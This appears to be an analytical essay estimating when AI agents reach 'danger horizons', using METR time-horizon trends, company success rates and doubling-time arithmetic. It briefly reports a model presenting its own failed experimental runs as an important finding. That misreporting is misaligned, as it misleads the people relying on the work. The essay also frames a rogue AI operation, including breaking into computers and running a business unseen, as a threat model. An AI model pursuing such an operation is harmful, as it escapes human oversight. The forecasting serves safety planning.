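OpenAI's data come from the tasks its researchers give to agents during their ordinary work. In September, OpenAI published an earlier set of success rates, covering January to July, and said that an AI classifier had judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would take. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and omitted from its graph any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

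Nobody timed people on these tasks, so their lengths are less certain than METR's human timings. Excluding uncertain outcomes may also have favoured the agents, because the remaining tasks are probably easier to check.

In November, OpenAI reported how often agents finished tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the following rates.

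| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates allow a rough estimate of the workplace horizon. The estimate assumes that the typical task in each range is at the range's geometric midpoint, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. METR's logistic curve then fits both October figures with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and a slope of about 0.66. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had horizons of about a work week on METR's benchmark. Dividing 40 hours by 2 hours 13 minutes gives a correction factor of about 18.

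The same curve gives an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes. That figure is much less reliable, because it comes from extending the curve far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the table.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve the software that runs trained models. If both kinds of task took people equally long and the success curve had a slope of 1, the agents' 50% horizons would differ by a factor of 11. The lengths may well differ, but a single correction factor for "AI research" is still too crude.

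In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". When OpenAI asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited people with them, but they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents' judgment may therefore be improving too, though interviews can't show how fast.

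Google gives comparable data in its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document that describes the model and its test results. Faisal reports a calculation from these data that implies an 80% horizon of about nine minutes on real work inside the company. The similarity to OpenAI's result is useful evidence because a quirk of OpenAI's classifier would not explain Google's result.

### Naam's case that the gap is large and growing

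That calculation is by the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam argues that influential forecasts greatly overestimate the length of research task that agents can do in practice. The argument rests on ratios of the form

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{80\% horizon estimated from benchmarks}}{\text{80\% horizon on a company's own work}}$$

Naam's numerator is a METR horizon estimated from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The denominator comes from OpenAI's or Google's internal success rates. Naam also calculates the fraction using the horizon predicted in the original AI 2027 scenario as the numerator.

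| Top of the fraction | Divided by OpenAI's internal horizon | Divided by Google's internal horizon |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benchmark estimate for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Benchmark estimate for the frontier, 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |

The September estimate is 26.7 hours, or 1,602 minutes. Dividing by 133 gives an internal horizon of 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing by 177 gives nine minutes for Google. For the comparison of matched models, Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI, the same as the simple curve through OpenAI's two October rates gives.

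The ratios for matched models are the most useful for correcting a horizon. They imply benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's model and six for Google's. These estimates are plausible, because METR's measurement of roughly 40 hours at 50% success would usually mean 8 to 10 hours at 80%. The September frontier estimate is about three times higher and would normally correspond to a 50% horizon of well over 100 hours. METR had not found a horizon that long for any public model even in November, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably too high.

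Naam also finds that the gap is widening, and Faisal puts the change at roughly a tripling since June. OpenAI's rates for March and October suggest that the widening is mostly a problem of reliability. Fitting the same curve to the March figures gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold, but the 80% horizon only 1.3-fold. A benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown 3.8-fold over those seven months. The gap therefore grew by about half at 50% success and roughly tripled at 80%.

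OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks but stayed almost as unreliable as before on short ones. The 80% figures are a closer guide to a rogue operation, in which one failure could expose everything, while the 50% figures are more relevant to research, where failed attempts can be discarded.

### Objections to the ratios

Critics have objected that the ECI is a poor stand-in for a task horizon. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 overall, with 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 on software. Converting overall scores into software horizons would therefore put Astra ahead of Fable, even though Fable did better on the software tests. This is a good reason not to trust a ratio to within a factor of two, but the index can't explain the whole gap, because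 METR's direct measurement of Astra gives a similar gap.

The 80% horizon is a bigger weakness in Naam's comparison. The forum reanalysis of METR's data argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high. If so, Naam's ratios for matched models shrink to three or four, and most of the apparent gap between benchmarks and real work comes from the error in METR's curve. This dispute doesn't affect the 50% comparison.

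Some of the tasks that researchers delegate may also be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that turns out to be in somebody else's system, or to make an unworkable idea work. These tasks still count as failures. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October success rates on the remaining tasks would be 54% and 41%. The 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 33 minutes and the 50% horizon to about three and a half hours, so the correction factor would fall from 18 to 11.

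Impossible tasks could also make the gap appear to grow. As agents improve, these tasks make up a larger share of the remaining failures, and the success curve flattens. If 15% of tasks were impossible in both months, the gap at 80% success would have doubled between March and October instead of tripling. Nobody has published the true share, and OpenAI may have removed some of these tasks along with the uncertain outcomes.

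A more basic problem is that people choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level work over time. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this change, because a four-hour task in October may be harder than a four-hour task in March. If so, agents improved more than the success rates suggest. But The Rundown AI points out that researchers may also have learned which tasks agents handle well, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

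One way to avoid this problem is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task was easy to score and people helped the models throughout, so the pilot provides little evidence about the size of the correction factor. Repeating it with messier tasks would show whether real work is falling further behind benchmarks.

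Internal data can also overstate what agents can do, because researchers delegate only work that they can describe. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, although Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this figure. In response, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that delegating tasks is not the same as automating a job, because people still do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to specify. He would expect people to remain a bottleneck even if agents succeeded at every delegated task.

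### Tests of judgment

METR and Epoch AI have tried to test this harder-to-specify work directly. In METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, models failed to design an AI evaluation that METR could use and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came close on the design task, where it was rated "borderline above the bar". Every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

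These results show a gap but don't measure its size. METR had only a few judgment tasks, and most of the human times in its new suite are estimates. A design that is nearly good enough might need one more hour of an expert's time, or the expert might have to start again. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

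Epoch AI tested six models on work that its employees regularly do, in five categories that included graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held them to the same standards as its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the scoring rubric's items on average.

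Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it. For instance, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models under test too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An agent that makes this kind of mistake could do days of competent work based on a false premise.

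The average probably understates how much Epoch can automate. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models master, the average will stay low even as agents take over more of the work. But newer models have not closed the gap. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch's own index, met the employee standard.

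### Where benchmarks understate ability

METR's horizons are based on the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A user with a larger budget can run several attempts and keep the best one. With a slope of 1 and four independent attempts, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an even chance of succeeding at least once on a task of about 210 hours. This is an upper limit, because attempts by the same model often fail for the same reason, and somebody has to recognise the successful one. When an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether a break-in worked, a larger budget could offset a good part of the correction.

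OpenAI's researchers already have budgets on this scale. In October, according to The Rundown AI, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day at list prices. Over two-thirds of researchers had four or more agents working in parallel at the busiest moment of a typical day.

METR's horizons may also be too short because its task lengths leave out the time people spend on failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis.

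Unassisted success is also too strict a standard for some purposes. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of the headcount. Agents with a two-hour workplace horizon can evidently be very valuable when a person corrects them. This matters for research acceleration, where people willingly help the agents, but a rogue agent would have to work without that help.

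Agents' performance on real work seems to be catching up with their benchmark results in some areas. Claude Fable 5.2 made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this gain enough to show that the model can do previously impossible tasks. The gap that Naam found between June and October may not keep growing.

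### Applying the correction

A danger horizon probably needs correcting if an analyst got it by adding up the human hours in a dangerous project, because those hours describe real work. In the invented six-month operation, the longest single piece of work took 120 hours. Multiplying by 18 gives a benchmark horizon of about 2,160 hours, which is slightly more than a work year and about four doublings beyond 120 hours.

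Other danger horizons are already on METR's scale, so multiplying them by 18 would count the gap between benchmarks and real work twice. The estimate of a day or two for a minimal rogue deployment came from comparing agents' benchmark horizons with what they could do inside companies. The estimate of about a work week for research acceleration came from the horizons that models had when Anthropic's researchers sped up.

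Analysts can also easily correct twice for missing context. OpenAI's task lengths may reflect how long its own staff would take, whereas METR's reflect how long a skilled newcomer would take. If newcomers at OpenAI took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, as METR's contractors did compared with maintainers, a workplace horizon of 2.2 insider hours would equal 11 to 40 newcomer hours. The top of that range matches METR's work week. An analyst who has already converted a specialist's estimate into newcomer hours should therefore correct by a much smaller factor, perhaps between one and four.

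For a project with several parts, it is better to correct the horizon for each part separately. Breaking into a computer may need little correction because the agent gets clear feedback, while running a convincing business for months may need a factor well above 18. The danger horizon is then set by the hardest part that the agent can't avoid or hand to a person. When the factor is in doubt, an early-warning threshold should use a value near the bottom of the plausible range, because with too large a correction, agents would become dangerous before they reached the threshold.

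## From doubling times to dates

Once an analyst has put a danger horizon on METR's scale, estimating when agents will reach it takes only two more numbers, the present frontier horizon and its doubling time. If the horizon is $H_0$ today and doubles every $d$ months, it will be $H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$ after $t$ months. Setting this equal to a target horizon $H^*$ and solving for $t$ gives the time to the crossing date:

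$$t = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain, and multiplying it by $d$ converts it to months. A horizon of one 40-hour work week must double 2.06 times to reach a work month and 5.64 times to reach a work year.

METR plots each horizon against the model's release date, so the months count from the release, not from METR's report. The latest report came out on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal, it put the horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. People were already using GPT-6 Astra by October, so the dates below count from 1 October. An earlier release would move them all earlier by the same amount.

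| Doubling time | METR estimate it comes from | Time to a work month | Time to a work year |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | January 2026, models since 2024 | 6 months (April 2027) | 16 months (February 2028) |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 | 7.4 months (May 2027) | 20 months (June 2028) |
| 4.3 months | January 2026, models since 2023 | 8.9 months (June 2027) | 24 months (October 2028) |
| 7 months | March 2025, models since 2019 | 14 months (December 2027) | 40 months (January 2030) |

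Someone who counted from the November report would expect a one-month horizon in early July 2027 instead of mid-May, and so would overestimate the remaining time by seven weeks.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR says its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. For a 40-hour horizon, that means 20 to 80 hours, which moves every date in the table by one doubling time either way. An error of the same size in the danger horizon would have the same effect. Some intervals are much wider. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) quotes a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

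### How seven months became 3.6

In March 2025, METR estimated that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for several periods on the old and new versions. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Models released since | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
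| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter for later periods. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025, compared with about 210 historically. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons outside software, in scientific question answering and competition mathematics, were also doubling every two to six months.

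The new suite also gives shorter doubling times than the old one, because of changes in the tasks rather than the models. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. These changes lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better, but acknowledges that it probably measures a slightly different trend. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 didn't change, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023.

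METR extended the suite again for its November update. Newsroom America reports that the new tasks include more open-ended ones and some estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. The resulting doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is within January's interval for models since 2023, so the sequence of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months is not clear evidence of steady acceleration. Compared with January's 89 days for models since 2024, 110 days would suggest that growth had slowed. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, got 129 days for the period since 2023 from the data available in October, almost the same as METR's January estimate.

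The longest tasks now strongly influence the recent trend, and most of their lengths are estimates. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. Reaching 40 hours from there by October 2026 takes a doubling every 3.5 months. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks were 50% too high, the true horizon would be about 27 hours, and the doubling time over that period would be 4.4 months. METR's point that errors in task length barely affect the doubling time applies to a trend fitted over many years, and much less to one fitted over a single year.

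The human times could also be biased. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, those tasks would take a typical expert longer than their listed times. Recent models' estimated horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

### Why growth might speed up

One argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI able to do any project people can do, however long, would have no finite horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such a system ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This seems right, but it doesn't show whether the faster growth would start at a horizon of a week or a decade.

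Cotra describes how the trend could steepen fairly soon. People can hardly split an hour of debugging between them, but they routinely split a month-long software project, using a design document and a list of separate jobs, and almost always split one that takes years. Once agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might therefore manage others and make progress on projects of any size.

Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the wider picture might itself be a two-month task. Even then, agents would need a horizon of two months instead of six. They would reach it 1.6 doublings earlier, or nearly six months sooner at the November rate.

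AI could also shorten the doubling time by speeding up the research that improves agents. Cotra argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This is the most worrying reason to distrust a constant doubling time, because agents would reach dangerous horizons before the dates in the table.

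METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, but public horizons don't yet show a speedup that large. If frontier horizons had also grown twice as fast, January's 4.3-month doubling time would have fallen to a little over two months, and agents would have gone from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to 40 hours in about six months, but they took up to ten. The acceleration may be confined to Anthropic, or it may show up more in its benchmark index than in horizons.

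AI 2027 forecast faster-than-exponential growth, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Its curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In August of that year, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models. A commenter called this strong evidence against the curve and could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon within the year. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still had an 80% horizon of about half an hour, three doublings short of four hours.

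AI 2027 has done better on research automation, which the horizon curve was meant to predict. Mowshowitz reads METR's November findings about Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The scenario seems to have predicted horizon growth too early and research acceleration too late, perhaps because the acceleration needed a shorter horizon than the forecasters assumed.

### Why growth might slow down

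The main argument for a slowdown is that the fast growth since 2024 came from scaling up reinforcement learning, and that developers are running out of room to do this without using much more computing power in total. They greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning in this period, starting from a small share of their computing power. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of the computing power for training a model, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase, from about a tenth of the total, nearly doubles the computing power needed. If reinforcement learning already takes up half, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

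On this view, the doubling time should return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, once developers can no longer expand reinforcement learning faster than everything else. METR's November estimate shows no such slowdown. It could still come in 2027, but a forecaster who expected it in 2026 should now be less confident in this view. Developers may have found other improvements in the meantime, some of them with AI's help.

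Total computing power is a later limit. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending for many more years, because continuing the recent growth after about 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Agents would reach a time horizon of one work year well before then if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, but only at about the time spending had to slow if it doubled every seven months.

Naam argues that growth on real work is already much slower than the extrapolations imply. The curves fitted earlier to OpenAI's success rates for March and October 2026 suggest that the 50% horizon on researchers' own tasks doubled about every five months and the 80% horizon about every 19 months, though the 80% figure is less certain. If a danger horizon requires reliable work in a real organisation, a doubling time from METR's benchmark could give a date that is much too early.

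### When equal multiples are not equally hard

The crossing formula assumes that every doubling is the same amount of progress, whether from three minutes to six or from one month to two. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's curve makes difficulty rise in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the data choose the shape of that line instead, with one shape for all models:

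$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 T)$$

Here $p$ is a model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time $T$, $\alpha$ is the model's ability, $\beta$ is a slope common to all models, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. The graph of $f$ was nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

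The new curves predicted success on groups of tasks left out of the fitting better than the standard method did, on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the correction hardly affects the starting point of 40 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they put $\alpha$ on a suitable scale, it matched METR's horizons almost exactly. They conclude that METR's figures may be a good measure of ability even where the figures aren't quite horizons.

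The reanalysis matters more for dates, because a crossing date depends on what $f$ looks like beyond 30 hours, where METR's earlier suite had no tasks. By definition, a model's 50% horizon $H$ is where $\alpha/\beta = f(\log_2 H)$. If $\alpha/\beta$ grows by $r$ each month, the time to reach a target becomes

$$t = \frac{f(\log_2 H^*) - f(\log_2 H_0)}{r}$$

If $f$ is a straight line of slope 1 and $r = 1/d$, this is the original formula. But if $f$ is twice as steep between a work week and a work month, agents would need 15 months instead of 7.4 to cross that stretch at the November rate. If it is as flat there as it was between 2 and 30 minutes, they would cross it almost at once. Cotra's point about splitting up long projects is a reason to expect a flat stretch, though the need to coordinate with other people is a reason to expect a steep one. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume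 in advance that longer tasks will follow the line found so far.

### What the measurements can tell apart

From 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted METR's data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a definite date. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because the early part of one looks like an exponential. Until growth slows, tiny differences in the data could change the estimate of where the curve levels off to almost any value.

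A single exponential no longer fits the whole period very well, because the doubling time for models since 2024 is less than half that for models since 2019. The growth rate may have stepped up once in 2024, when developers began to expand reinforcement learning, or it may have been rising gradually. Both would have produced much the same measurements so far. After a single step, the doubling time should stay near 3.6 months or lengthen, while under gradual acceleration it should keep shrinking.

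The four hypothetical curves below show how long it could take to tell different trends apart. All four start at a task horizon of 40 hours, and the first three begin with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Growth from 40 hours | Horizon after one year | Months to a work month | Months to a work year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 580 hours | 7.0 | 16 |
| Constant 3.6-month doubling | 400 hours | 7.4 | 20 |
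| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 320 hours | 7.8 | 26 |
| Immediate return to 7-month doubling | 130 hours | 14 | 40 |

After a year, the horizons from the first three curves would still be within a factor of two of each other, which is about the usual error in a single measurement. All three would by then exceed a work month. A return to seven-month doublings would be easier to detect, because the horizon would be only a third of what constant growth predicts.

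Testing several models would help to separate the curves, but running the same agent on the same task many times wouldn't help much, because the results tend to be the same. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data consist entirely of successes or entirely of failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if every run were independent. More long tasks with measured human times would be much more valuable, but they are the most expensive to produce.

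### How past forecasts did

In February 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time from there would have given spring 2028 for a work-week horizon. METR had also noted that growth since 2024 looked faster, perhaps doubling every three to five months, but this was based on only six models. A four-month doubling time would have given December 2026, only a couple of months after agents reached that horizon. The faster trend gave the better forecast, but because it had less data behind it, giving it limited weight would have been reasonable at the time.

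Extrapolations from the slower rate stayed popular. The newsletter Understanding AI started from a time horizon of about three hours for GPT-5, assumed it would double every six or seven months, and expected agents to handle month-long tasks in 2028. The same assumptions imply week-long tasks between June and October 2027, 8 to 12 months later than agents reached them.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours. The long-run trend of a little less than two doublings a year implied somewhat under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the forecast because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. At least some of the time, it solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated at more than eight hours. In March, Cotra wrote that the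 January forecast already looked much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

By November the measured horizon was well above Cotra's January median, but only around the 80th percentile of that forecast, and one outcome in five should fall above that. The March guess may turn out too high. From 40 hours at the start of October, a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 70 hours at the end of December. Part of the difference is that Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead of the trend. Extending the same growth from Claude Opus 4.5 gives only eight and a half hours for February, when Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of 12 hours. It is safer to start a projection from the fitted line than from a record-breaking model, because the record may be partly luck, which would inflate the projection for every later date.

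Forecasters have not always underestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. OpenAI's public models also did not exceed METR's upper projection for April 2026, which was intended as an upper bound.

More recent forecasts have instead been too low. Cotra's January median allowed for faster growth than the long-run trend, but agents still passed it by the autumn. Understanding AI, which made no such allowance, was further off.

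This record is a good reason not to assume that the trend will slow just because its implications seem extreme, but a weaker reason to forecast further acceleration. Growth has been unusually fast since 2024, so forecasts based on the longer trend were all likely to look slow. The record is also limited to benchmark horizons, and Naam's comparison suggests that horizons on real work have grown more slowly.

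The horizon has doubled about 16 times since GPT-2. Reaching a work month takes two more doublings, which would happen in 2027 at every rate METR estimates. Reaching a work year takes nearly six, more than a third of the number so far, on tasks of a length that nobody has properly tested. At the same rates, that would happen between February 2028 and January 2030, and the range is wider if the growth rate itself could change. A good fit to past data can't narrow this range much, because progress over the next few years depends on computing power, research methods and laws, all of which may change.

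## Why uncertainty about the dangerous length moves the date so little

Estimates of the danger horizon are much rougher than measurements of the frontier horizon. For the invented six-month operation, reasonable estimates ranged from 120 to 430 hours, even with agreed hours for every component. But at the November growth rate, agents would reach 430 hours less than seven months after reaching 120. Horizons grow exponentially, so a large error in the dangerous length causes a fairly small error in the date.

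Suppose the true danger horizon is $r$ times the one an analyst chose. The crossing date then moves by

$$d \log_2\left(\frac{rH^*}{H_0}\right) - d \log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right) = d \log_2 r$$

The present horizon $H_0$ and the chosen danger horizon $H^*$ both cancel out of the shift in the date, so the same proportional error in $H^*$ moves the date by the same number of months whether the analyst chose a work week or a work year. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling and 23 months at seven. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January update, describes the change in growth as a rise from about 3.3-fold a year to tenfold. At tenfold growth, each factor of ten in the danger horizon moves the date by one year.

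Kwa and colleagues made an early form of this argument in 2025, writing that even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to agents that could do a large share of software tasks that take days or weeks. They trusted the slope of the trend more than any single horizon because the errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated. If a task suite is unusually easy, for example, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole trend line without changing its slope.

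The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human task times could change horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At the November rate, a factor of 2.3 moves the date for reaching a given horizon by about four months. A 10% change in the doubling time moves the date for reaching a horizon of one work year by two months.

### What the known corrections cost

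The same formula converts corrections to the danger horizon into delays.

| Correction | Factor | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months | Delay at 7 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% success instead of 50%, at the usual ratio | 4 | 2.0 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 80% success, at Claude Opus 4.6's ratio | about 10 | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| Real work at 50% success | 18 | 4.2 | 15 months | 29 months |
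| Real work at 80% success | 33 | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 99% success, if agents fail at a constant rate | 69 | 6.1 | 22 months | 43 months |

Changing the size of a correction often moves the date less than one might expect. Removing impossible tasks from OpenAI's data might lower the 50% correction for real work from 18 to 11, but that brings the date forward by less than three months. The forum reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* would make a bigger difference. If METR's 80% horizons are ten times too high, requiring 80% success delays the date by about 19 months instead of seven.

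Each correction multiplies the required horizon, so the delays add up, and several modest corrections can together change the forecast a lot. Suppose a dangerous project requires a month of real work at 80% success. Starting from a benchmark horizon of 40 hours at 50% success, agents need two doublings to reach a month, two more for the higher success rate and five for the gap between benchmark tasks and real work. Those nine doublings take 33 months, which puts the date in mid-2029 instead of May 2027.

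### Ord's half-life and the 99% horizon

The 69-fold correction for 99% success comes from a model by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance at a 40-hour task and a 25% chance at an 80-hour one. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has an even chance on Monday and another on Tuesday, it gets through both days only a quarter of the time.

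If the failure rate is constant, the task length at which success is 99% is $h \times \ln(0.99)/\ln(0.5)$, or about $h/69$. A 40-hour horizon would therefore come with a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data roughly as well as METR's own, with one parameter fewer, but it did not fit the human results. Human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts less than 1% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

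Ord has since dropped the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate can rise or fall as a task goes on:

$$p = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $s$ sets the scale. The failure rate is constant when $\kappa$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when $\kappa$ is below 1. Hamilton found $\kappa$ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

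If an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, its 99% horizon is shorter than that of an agent with the same 50% horizon and a constant failure rate, because more of its failures come early enough to affect short tasks. With $\kappa$ at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1,160 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Closing that gap would take 10.2 doublings, or 37 months at the November rate, compared with 22 months if the failure rate were constant.

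On METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1, the 50% horizon is 99 times the 99% horizon, a gap of 24 months. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well and nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success. They diverge where there is hardly any data. Ord reports that in Hamilton's fits the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one, a difference of about 16 months. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The logarithmic argument is therefore a poor fit for a danger horizon that requires near-perfect reliability, because nobody knows how large the error could be.

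The curves also can't show why the failure rate seems to fall. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same logistic curve. For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would succeed on 28% of four-hour tasks, but with the mixture it succeeds on 45%, because most of the remaining successes come from the easier tasks. The failure rate can therefore seem to fall even if the agent isn't getting better at recovering from mistakes.

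Repeated runs provide some evidence of how much requiring reliability would delay the date, which matters for an operation that has to do the same job again and again. If runs were independent and the slope were 1, an agent's horizon for succeeding four times in a row would be 5.3 times shorter than for succeeding once, a delay of almost nine months. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría that found a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, or about four and a half months. The delay is shorter because agents that complete a task once can usually complete it again.

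### Errors in the growth rate don't cancel

If the doubling time is wrong by $\Delta d$, the crossing date moves by

$$\Delta d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

so the error grows with every doubling still to come. Starting from 40 hours, a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 delays a one-month horizon by seven months and a one-year horizon by 19. A tenfold error in the danger horizon costs 12 months at the faster rate. For any danger horizon above about 460 hours, the choice between these two doubling times therefore matters more than a tenfold error in the target.

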